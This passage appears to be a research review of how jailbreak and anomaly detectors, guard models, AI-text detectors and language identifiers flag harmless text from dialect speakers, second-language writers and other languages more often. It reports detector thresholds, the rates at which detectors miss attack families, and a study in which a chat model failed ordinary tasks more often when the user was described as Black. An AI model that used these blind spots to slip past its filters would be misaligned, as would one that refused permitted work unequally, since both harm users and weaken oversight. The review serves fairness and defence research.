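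MTK's harmless references are 300 prompts from Dolly and 300 from Alpaca, both public collections of instructions, and 200 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. MTK may treat a user's prompts as unusual if they resemble none of these, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this for any group of people.

MTK's score varied between about 0.82 and 0.93 with other choices of reference prompts. The score is on the same ranking scale that Fomin used, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

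Zhang and colleagues also set several other detectors to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, then tested them on OR-Bench. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55%. HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer's activations, flagged 32%. MTK flagged only 2%, but it already had OR-Bench prompts among its references. When they added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, SelfDefend's rate fell to 26%. Some detectors then missed more attacks, and one detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend and HSF are harm classifiers, so their errors come from alarming words rather than unusual form. But their thresholds failed for the same reason, which is that too few of the calibration prompts resembled the ones that came later.

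The detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* also depends on a sample of about 1,200 harmless prompts from the GoalFrameBench collection. It scores a new prompt by how much of the prompt's internal representation does not fit the pattern in that sample.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a different internal signal. It estimated the model's uncertainty about each next token at several layers and measured how steadily that uncertainty rose or fell over the prompt. When harmful prompts were compared with ordinary harmless ones, the best version of the measure had an average ranking score of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and 0.76 on Gemma. When the harmless prompts were instead written to resemble harmful requests, the averages fell to about 0.35 on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma, which means the measure tended to rank harmless prompts as more suspicious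 than harmful ones.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is "a comparative score relative to a chosen reference benign set". They did not set a threshold, and they expect ordinary requests to cause fewer problems than the deliberately difficult ones they tested. But they note that how a tokenizer splits text affects the uncertainty they measured. Tokenizers split some languages much more finely than others, so a user's language could plausibly change the score.

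### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues directly tested whether a threshold calibrated on one set of harmless prompts works on another. They used four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each, which is small by current standards: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They compared four internal detectors with the windowed perplexity filter:

- MTK, using its designers' released code
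- GradSafe, which looks at the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model's parameters and compares them with those for known unsafe prompts
- HiddenDetect, which looks for activations associated with refusing a request
- a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts

Only MTK and windowed perplexity look for unusualness. The others look for signs of harm.

For each combination of detector and model, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless Dolly prompts. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. These were the false positive rates:

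| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

MTK flagged 2 to 5 times as many harmless prompts as intended, and windowed perplexity flagged 2 to 3.5 times as many. On 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the flagging rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

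If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, MTK's rates would imply that ToxicChat prompts scored about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation higher than Dolly prompts (about 0.5 to 0.7 for windowed perplexity). Real scores may not follow such curves, but the comparison suggests that the shifts in the worked example are plausible.

Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the excess could still be chance, because a sample of 200 prompts is small. The size of the Dolly sample doesn't explain the gap, because MTK had a lower false positive rate when they calibrated it on ToxicChat samples that were just as small. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

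Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe probably comes from their reference prompts, which include Dolly prompts. Other Dolly prompts therefore get especially low anomaly scores, so a threshold set on them is too low for everyone else. This can't explain the results for windowed perplexity, which has no reference prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues showed that a threshold can fail when the source of the prompts changes, but they did not break down any false positive rate by language, dialect or group of users, so we can't tell which people receive the extra flags. The 5% threshold could have failed because real users write less formally, ask about different things, paste in code or use other languages, and the results don't show which of these explanations is right.

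The only comparison involving a particular language uses one of the twelve attack families, which consists of harmful requests translated into Zulu. After calibration on real users' prompts, MTK caught 75% of these attacks on Llama 3 but only 3% on Llama 2, so at least on Llama 2, writing in Zulu isn't enough to trigger a flag. Even so, the Zulu attacks on Llama 2 had a ranking score of 0.90, which means they usually scored higher than harmless prompts. Without harmless Zulu prompts for comparison, it is impossible to know how much of this was due to the language and how much to the request.

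### What recalibration costs

An operator can correct the average false positive rate by calibrating the threshold on real users' prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across the twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The higher detection rates came from a threshold that flagged 24% of real users' harmless prompts on Llama 2 and 12% on Llama 3.

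Windowed perplexity started with a lower average detection rate, between 23% and 36% with the Dolly threshold, and fell to between 12% and 25%. It still caught every attack in SAA, a family of gibberish attacks, on three of the four models.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. With the recalibrated threshold, MTK caught only 11% of SAA attacks on Llama 2. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them but raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator worried about this attack might lower the threshold. A group with higher scores would then probably gain more false positives than the average user, as in the worked example.

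Because attacks are rare, an operator may need a stricter target, but the detectors then miss even more attacks. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, and MTK caught between 12.5% and 37%.

MTK's reference prompts also affect which attacks it catches. In one experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Tehabsim and colleagues did not run a similar experiment with the harmless references, such as adding prompts in a dialect to see whether its speakers got fewer false positives.

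### Detectors that held up on unfamiliar prompts

Some evidence points the other way. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LoD, a detector for models that accept both images and text. Its final stage is a one-class detector, which learns only from harmless examples. Liang and colleagues trained it on 320 harmless inputs based on GQA, a collection of questions about everyday images. They set the threshold to flag 10% of about 100 harmless inputs from a different collection, MM-Vet2.

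They then scored harmless art, computer science and mathematics questions from MMMU, a collection that tests knowledge of many academic subjects. The average scores were close to those for other MM-Vet2 inputs, and all were well below the threshold:

| Model | MM-Vet2 | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.335 |
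| CogVLM | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.207 |

The largest upward shift was for mathematics on CogVLM, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The mathematics scores were also less spread out than the MM-Vet2 scores, so the filter may have flagged no larger a share of the mathematics questions. Liang and colleagues report averages and spreads for this test, but not the share of questions above the threshold.

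This is good evidence that unfamiliar subject matter doesn't always raise an anomaly score. LoD's design may explain this. A classifier at each layer first estimates how likely the input is to be unsafe, and the one-class stage receives only these estimates. An unfamiliar mathematics question can therefore score as normal if the classifiers rate it as harmless. A perplexity filter has no such step, so the result may not apply to it. Complex requests can still raise LoD's score. In one example, a harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an attack.

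The test varied the subject of the questions but not their language or dialect. It is unknown whether the classifiers in LoD wrongly treat a dialect as a sign of harm. If they do, the one-class stage receives that error as part of its input.

Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, report a similar result for another detector of attacks on models that accept images. They trained it on 239 harmless image-text pairs and on copies altered to imitate features of attacks. When they trained it on MM-Vet and tested it on harmless prompts from a different collection, SEED-Bench, its ranking score fell only from 0.977 to 0.972. When they trained it on SEED-Bench and tested it on MM-Vet, the score fell from 0.947 to 0.940. Both collections are standard benchmarks, and they did not compare languages or dialects.

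A stable ranking score also doesn't guarantee a stable false positive rate, because the score doesn't depend on any particular threshold. Jing and colleagues rewrote harmless MM-Vet prompts to be longer, more complex or based on a template. SelfGuard flagged 20% of them, and the five other detectors in the test flagged between 27% and 40%. In a separate test of 218 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, SelfGuard flagged 18%.

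## Are dialect speakers and second-language writers of English flagged more often?

To find out whether some dialects of English score as more unusual than others, researchers have compared pairs of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used three collections of pairs:

- about 1,200 reasoning problems, which speakers of African American English had rewritten from standard American English
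- tweets in African American English, which people had rewritten in standard American English
- passages of standard American English, which a program had converted into five dialects by applying grammatical rules

Yang ran the reasoning problems through nine language models and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. The African American English version had higher average entropy in 93% of pairs.

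Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, whereas perplexity depends on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. Yang also measured this probability, in nine models without chat training. The negative log probability per token was on average 0.56 higher for the African American English versions, which makes their perplexity about 1.75 times as high. The ratio was between about 1.6 and 1.9 in every model.

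Yang also tested the other dialects, and standard text with random typing errors, on a wider set of models. The table gives the median ratio of each version's perplexity to that of the matching standard text.

| Version | Rule-generated passages | Tweets | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | – | – |
| Indian English | 3.99 | – | – |
| African American English | 3.13 | 2.89 | 1.65 |
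| Appalachian English | 2.10 | – | – |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | – | – |
| Standard English with 5% of characters deleted | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.43 |

To these models, African American English is about as surprising as standard English with one character in twenty missing.

Each collection has a weakness. The reasoning problems come from public benchmarks, so the models may have seen the standard versions in training, which would make those versions look more predictable. The people who rewrote the tweets may have tidied up informal spelling as well as dialect. A program that applies dialect rules can produce sentences that no speaker would write. But African American English scored higher in all three collections, and they share no weakness that would explain it.

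*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports an even larger gap in a test on 2,000 real tweets. The perplexity of the later part of a tweet was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high in African American English as in standard English, depending on the model. This probably overstates the gap, because a language model wrote the standard versions and machine-written text tends to be predictable.

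In the same study, even when a tweet began in African American English, a standard English continuation was more predictable to all six models than one in the dialect. The difference was largest for negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". A filter that scores each message together with the earlier conversation might therefore still give writers of the dialect higher anomaly scores.

### Tokenizers, activations and model size

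Tokenization explains little of the gap. When Yang fed the models text one character at a time, entropy was still higher for African American English in 93% of pairs. With ordinary tokenizers, the dialect needed only about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, so Zychlinski and Kainan's filter, which counts characters per token, would probably treat the two similarly. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English, despite having the highest perplexity of the five dialects.

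Filters that read activations could also detect dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a reasoning problem was in African American or standard English, and it was at least 99% accurate for all nine models. Some of that accuracy may come from other differences between the two versions, such as punctuation. The result shows that the information is available to a detector like MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, but it doesn't show that MTK's score depends on it.

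GradSafe, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, instead measures how training on a prompt would change a model's parameters. Yang compared the directions of such changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The two versions of the same problem averaged 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English averaged 0.57. Such a detector could therefore be quite sensitive to dialect, although nobody seems to have tested GradSafe for this.

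Larger models don't appear to solve the problem. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested DeepMind's Gopher models, which had up to 280 billion parameters, on tweets that software had associated with African American or white users. Perplexity fell for both groups as the models grew, but the gap between them did not close. In the more recent test on tweets, the ratio between the two varieties was 4.4 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 4.2 for one with 14 billion.

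One likely reason is that very little African American English reaches the models' training data.

### Social class

The evidence on class is weaker. Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, collected 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 television shows and films and labelled each show by the class and race of its main characters. They chose fiction because collecting information about real people's class raises privacy problems. They then measured perplexity with three language models and concluded that lower class goes with higher perplexity. For shows set in the United States, the averages were:

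| Main characters | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Lower class | 329 | 275 |
| Lower and middle class | – | 343 |
| Middle class | – | 229 |
| Middle and upper class | 260 | 206 |
| Upper class | – | 302 |

Upper-class white characters had higher perplexity than lower-class ones, so perplexity did not fall steadily as class rose. Some categories also depend on a single show. *Arrested Development* is the only American show about upper-class white characters, and its score may reflect an eccentric script more than the speech of rich people. The study gives some reason to suspect a class gap, but data from real users would test this much better.

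### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

AI-text detectors come close to a natural experiment in judging people by how predictable their writing is. Many use low perplexity as the warning sign, because language models tend to produce predictable text. A false positive here is a person's own writing that the detector labels as machine-generated.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice or test essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity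 than the other TOEFL essays.

To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share of those essays flagged fell to 11.8%. They also asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the average share of those flagged rose to 56.7%. The second result is less convincing, because the detectors could have been picking up the text ChatGPT had written. That can't explain the first result, since ChatGPT's edits to the TOEFL essays led to fewer flags.

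The study also examined abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the main language had lower perplexity than the others.

The comparison between the two sets of essays is flawed because the writers differed in age as well as first language, and they wrote on different subjects for different purposes. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2.

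### What later studies found

Some later work supports the finding. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Stowe and colleagues tested sixteen detectors and found that they labeled essays by English learners as machine-written more often. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in these detectors, reports that they also perform less consistently on dialectal and informal English. Its main measure is recall, the share of one kind of text that a detector identifies correctly, so the gaps don't translate directly into false positive rates for dialect speakers.

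Other work found less bias or none. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin has a commercial interest in reporting little bias, though short texts are generally harder to classify. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

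In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the essays that Liang and colleagues had used through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is well below the 2023 average of 61.2%, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

However, Plagramme's scores were practically unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so low perplexity doesn't seem to explain why it flagged the TOEFL essays. A detector that doesn't rely on perplexity can still flag second-language writers more often, perhaps because it has learned some other feature of their writing.

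The same researchers found no systematic bias in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners of Czech and 1% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, with up to 100 essays in each group. Among more advanced writers, with only 29 essays in each group, it flagged none of the learners' essays and one of the native speakers' (3.5%).

A formatting detail made a detector that the researchers had trained seem to favour native writers. It flagged 28% of the Czech schoolchildren's essays and 48% of the learners'. The researchers then noticed that the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the screen. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the children's essays, which is higher than the learners' rate.

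Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the doubts that come with comparing different groups of writers by comparing two versions of the same document. They used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of academic English, each paired with a version professionally edited by a native speaker. To measure false positives, they used only manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when few writers could have used ChatGPT.

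The 13 detectors flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the unedited manuscripts, and editing moved their results in different directions:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

MAGE and RADAR were trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, while the other three detectors calculate their scores from a language model's probabilities. For two of those three, making the English sound more native increased false positives.

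Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so their results can't show how much worse non-native writers fare. The extreme rates may also be due to unsuitable default thresholds. An editing company supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the authors, although the results do little to promote its services.

### Plain words and spelling mistakes

The Czech study suggests why editing can raise the number of flags. Second-language writers may use a small, common vocabulary, which makes their text easier to predict, but they may also make spelling and grammar mistakes, which make it harder to predict. An editor who mainly corrects mistakes removes the unpredictability they add but leaves much of the predictability that comes from the vocabulary.

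Al Ali and colleagues measured the balance between the two with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Their averages correspond to roughly these perplexities:

| Writers | Second-language | Native |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, mostly intermediate learners and schoolchildren | 32 | 24 |
| Czech, advanced learners and pupils aged 16 to 18 | 19 | 17 |
| English, TOEFL essays and American eighth-graders | 12 | 20 |

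In Czech, the less advanced learners' writing was harder to predict than native speakers' writing. For more advanced learners, the difference from native speakers could be due to chance. In English, the second-language essays were easier to predict. Al Ali and colleagues think mistakes have a larger effect in Czech because its words take many different endings, which gives learners more chances to get them wrong.

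A filter against gibberish attacks flags high perplexity rather than low, so the results from AI-text detectors can't simply be applied to it. If anything, a high-perplexity threshold should flag the TOEFL writers less often than the American pupils. The people at risk are second-language writers who misspell words or use unusual grammar, especially in short messages. The same learner could score unusually low on a careful essay and unusually high on a hurried question.

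NVIDIA's second check is an exception because it flags long text with low perplexity. If it counts length in characters, it flags a text with a perplexity of 12 once it exceeds about 1,100 characters, while a text with a perplexity of 20 can reach about 1,800. It could therefore flag a TOEFL candidate's 1,500-character essay but not an American pupil's essay of the same length. NVIDIA scores text with GPT-2 Large, so the actual limits would differ, and nobody appears to have run these essays through the check.

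### Toxicity classifiers and the people who label the data

The best-known evidence of a safety system treating African American English differently comes from toxicity classifiers, which are harm classifiers designed to detect rude or abusive language.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive or hateful content. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. In both collections, tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled toxic.

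One of the classifiers trained on the labelled tweets wrongly marked as offensive about 46% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. The rate was about 9% for tweets that the software associated with white users.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and tested them on new tweets that dialect software had sorted into two groups, one of them African American English. Classifiers from all five collections tended to label the African American English tweets as abusive more often. The classifier trained on one collection labelled about 17% of these tweets offensive, compared with under 7% of the other group.

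The dialect labels came from software trained on the words in tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. The software could have treated slang or swearing as dialect, and so picked out tweets that were more likely to be offensive anyway. Sap and colleagues therefore also tested tweets by people who had stated their own race, and their classifiers still labelled tweets by African Americans as offensive more often.

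Another objection is that the groups' tweets might contain different amounts of offensive language. Davidson and colleagues addressed part of this by comparing only tweets that contained the same potentially offensive word. Differences between the groups remained, so the frequency of those words does not fully explain them. Sap and colleagues' false positive rates also account for different base rates, because they include only tweets that annotators had not called offensive.

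Annotators' judgement of what is offensive is in doubt, because an annotator who doesn't know a dialect may take a friendly expression for an insult. Sap and colleagues tested this by telling some annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. These annotators were significantly less likely to rate the African American English tweets as offensive than annotators who weren't told.

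Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Better labels would help a toxicity classifier but would not reduce the perplexity gap that Yang measured. An operator who runs both a classifier of this kind and a perplexity filter could flag speakers of African American English for two separate reasons.

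### Current guard models

These toxicity classifiers are old for the field, and guard models have replaced many of them. Published tests of current guard models on African American English are hard to find. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested several guard models on text that mentions particular groups, which concerns who a text is about rather than how its author writes. Llama Guard flagged 21.5% of mentions of cisgender people and 38.1% of mentions of transgender people, and Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6% and 68.3%.

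Other tests of recent models suggest that dialect can still affect how they classify text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how six models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The analysis kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after a program translated them into standard English and back. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got different labels in dialect and in standard English. A guard model built on a language model might be similarly inconsistent, although a different label isn't necessarily a harsher one.

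*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best-performing emotion classifiers in its sample wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in African American English. If a guard model also wrongly detects anger in the dialect, it could produce more false positives, but emotion classifiers and guard models have different tasks.

Chat models can also refuse requests without a separate filter. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia and varied the wording of the instruction. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the task without openly refusing, for instance by asking for the full prompt, in these numbers of cases:

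| Instruction | Failures without an open refusal |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 95 |
| African American English | 116 |
| Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) | 16 |
| Standard English, with the user described as a Black man | 630 |

The other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a kind of jailbreak because the models refused far less when dialect conveyed a user's identity than when the prompt stated it. But the instruction in African American English produced slightly more failures than a plain standard instruction, so most of the contrast comes from how badly the model handled the stated identity.

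In the study, only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers wrote that wording themselves with help from a language model. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a chat model responds to real dialect speakers, and it didn't test a guard model.

### From higher scores to more flags

Researchers have measured higher perplexity for African American English in several text collections and with many models. This suggests, but does not show, that deployed anomaly-based filters flag its speakers more often. The size of any such effect depends on the filter's threshold and on how much harmless prompts vary.

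Suppose the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed among harmless standard English prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. Given Yang's average gap of 0.56, a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts would flag about 4% of the same prompts in African American English. If the standard deviation were 0.44, as Al Ali and colleagues found among the American pupils' essays, a 1% threshold would flag about 15%. The lower estimate is more plausible because prompts on all sorts of subjects probably vary more than school essays do.

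With a high enough threshold, the gap could make no difference to whether many prompts are flagged. A prompt with a perplexity of 60 in standard English might score about 105 in African American English. NVIDIA's first check would pass both versions because its default threshold is far higher, but a threshold of 100 would flag only the African American English version.

Second-language writers' prompts could score higher or lower than native speakers' prompts, depending on the language, the writer's proficiency and how carefully they wrote.

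A direct test would take little effort. Yang's paired reasoning problems are harmless in both versions, so a researcher could run them through a deployed filter at its actual threshold and count the flags in each dialect. A similar test for second-language writers would need their real prompts, mistakes included, because polished essays leave out the writing most likely to get high anomaly scores.

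## Are people who write in other languages, or mix languages, flagged more often?

A person who writes in Hindi, or who switches between Hindi and English mid-sentence, faces more kinds of filtering error than a speaker of an English dialect. An English-language scoring model may assign the text a low probability. Software may also have to identify the language first, and a mistake there can determine how the rest of the system treats the message.

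NVIDIA warns that its perplexity checks produce more false positives outside English but gives no rates, and researchers have rarely tested anomaly-based filters language by language. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of language identification software and guard models.

### How software identifies a language

Language identification software usually relies on short sequences of letters. During training, it counts how often each sequence occurs in sample texts from each language. It then labels a new message with the language in which the message's sequences are most likely. A few misleading sequences can change the result for a five-word message, but they have little effect in a news article with hundreds of sequences.

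Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a tweet in African American English: "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" "Den" is a spelling of "then", and "finna" means "about to". The popular open-source language identifier langid.py classified the tweet as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, probably because "af" and "den" are both very common words in Danish.

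Another tweet, which used "af" seven times, got the same label with the same confidence. Many language identifiers count each repetition as new evidence. If "af" were ten times as likely in Danish as in English, seven uses would favour Danish by ten million to one. So a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

### Short messages in dialect

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, sorted tweets from 2013 with the same kind of dialect software as the toxicity studies. Among tweets that the software associated with African American users, the language identifier langid.py classified 13.2% as non-English, compared with 7.6% of those the software associated with white users. They read 300 of the tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had labelled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another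 language.

Spelling explains at least part of the gap. People tweeting in African American English often spell words as they sound, such as "sumn" for "something" and "iont" for "I don't". Of the words most typical of African American users, 79% were missing from a large English dictionary, compared with 58% of those most typical of white users.

Length could also have contributed, since the African American English tweets tended to be shorter. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length, using 2,500 from each group in each of four length ranges. These are the shares that four identifiers failed to recognise as English:

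| Identifier | Up to 5 words: African American | Up to 5 words: white | Over 15 words: African American | Over 15 words: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 32.0% | 29.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| IBM Watson | 37.2% | 22.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 12.4% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Twitter | 46.0% | 26.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

All four language identifiers did poorly on short tweets, and three had their largest gap between African American and white users there. About 42% of the tweets associated with African American users had five words or fewer. With langid.py, the gap was small for short tweets, but the error rate on the longest tweets was 19 times as high for African American users. Twitter's identifier did worse for white users on the longest tweets.

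These tools are old, and current ones may well do better. The 2016 study also showed that the problem can be fixed. When langid.py labelled a tweet as non-English, the researchers checked whether its words were typical of American Twitter users. On new tweets with strong features of African American English, this second check raised the share recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%. The dialect had been hard to identify as English mainly because langid.py was trained on more standard text.

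### Romanised and mixed text

Romanised text causes a similar problem. A language identifier trained on Hindi only in Devanagari has no Hindi letter sequences to match against "kya" or "nahi", so it labels them as whichever Latin-script language is closest. Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling, so even an identifier trained on some of it will keep encountering spellings that were not in its training data.

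Code-switched messages are hard to label by language. Most identifiers give one label to a whole message, and no single label is right for "Kal meeting hai, can you send the slides?" The software could label each word separately, but a single word provides only a few letters of evidence, and some words are spelled the same in both languages. In romanised Hindi, "to" can mean "then", "me" can mean "in", and "are" can be an exclamation like "hey".

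### What happens after a wrong label

The simplest way for an operator to use a language label is to reject anything that isn't in a supported language. Blodgett and O'Connor acknowledge that some of their own co-authors did something similar with tweets, discarding all non-English ones before analysing opinions. They calculate that doing this with Twitter's identifier would make opinions in African American users' shortest tweets look 27% less frequent than they are, relative to white users' opinions.

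In a safety filter, the same errors would become false positives. An English-only service that used Twitter's identifier would reject 46% of harmless messages from African American users and 26% from white users if their messages were like the shortest tweets. Chatbot prompts are often longer than five words, so the real rates would probably be lower.

An operator could instead use the label to choose a scoring model or a threshold. Suppose a perplexity filter has one scoring model for each language. If the identifier labels "Bored af den my phone finna die" as Danish, the Danish model will assign most of the words a low probability, and the tweet will score much higher than under the English model. Romanised Hindi labelled as English has the same problem, so adding a model for Hindi in Devanagari might not help people who type Hindi in Latin letters.

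A rule based on script doesn't need to identify the language, but it groups romanised Hindi with English, as the exemption in Zychlinski and Kainan's characters-per-token filter does.

### Filters on training data

Developers also use language identification to collect training text from the web, and its errors can affect how later models score people's writing. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages. These did about as well on test sentences as earlier identifiers, which had scored above 90% on tests covering as many as 1,366 languages. But when people checked the web text collected with the new identifiers, they found that for many of the less common languages, only around 5% was in the right language.

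One cause is that these languages are rare online. Suppose a web crawl contains 100 million sentences, of which 10,000 are in a particular small language. A language identifier finds 95% of those, or 9,500. It also mistakes one in 500 of the other sentences for that language, which adds about 200,000. Less than 5% of the sentences it collects are in that language, even though it mislabels few of the sentences it checks. The same base-rate problem makes most flags wrong when attacks are rare.

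Caswell and colleagues also attribute errors to similarities between languages, differences between web text and training text, and language identifiers that are too simple. Using better techniques, they collected at least 100,000 relatively clean sentences in each of more than 500 languages, so developers can reduce the problem. If developers don't, a model trained on the mislabeled text will learn little of the actual language and will probably keep assigning it low probability.

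Other filters remove text that looks low in quality or toxic. According to Haq and Saldías, Deas and colleagues found that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data. The dialect made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, but that share alone doesn't show how much the filters removed, because people may also write in the dialect less often on the kinds of pages that developers collect.

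Removing a language variety from training data could make it rarer in that data with each generation of models. A model trained on less of the variety will give it lower probability, so a perplexity filter that uses the model will score it as more unusual. If developers also use perplexity to select the next model's training text, they will discard even more of it. This cycle is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured it over several generations.

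Automated quality checks on training data can fail for less common languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own guard model, describes using language models to translate training examples into 46 languages and another model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so using it would have removed nearly all of the harmful Amharic examples. Astroware turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

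### Invisible and mixed-script characters

Some filters look for unusual characters instead of unusual wording. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters with no visible form of their own. An attacker can put them inside a word to stop a filter from recognising it, so a designer may flag or delete them all.

Some languages need invisible characters for standard spelling. The letters of a Persian word normally join up, but the prefix of a present-tense verb such as "miravam" ("I go") should look separate without a full space. Writers do this with a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that stops two letters from joining. Many verbs and plurals need one, so most carefully typed Persian paragraphs will contain several. People who type quickly often use an ordinary space or nothing at all, so a filter that flags the character would penalise the more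 careful writers.

South Asian scripts use both this character and its counterpart, the zero-width joiner, to control how consonants combine. In Sinhala, the standard spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner. Many emoji, such as the woman doctor, also contain one. A designer who tests a filter on English messages will quickly notice the false positives on emoji and may exempt them, without realising that Sinhala needs the same exemption.

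Deleting zero-width characters is less severe than blocking the message, and developers often do it when cleaning text. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed them when checking a multilingual dataset for duplicates, which was harmless for that purpose. But a filter that deletes them before passing a prompt to a chatbot changes the spelling of ordinary Persian.

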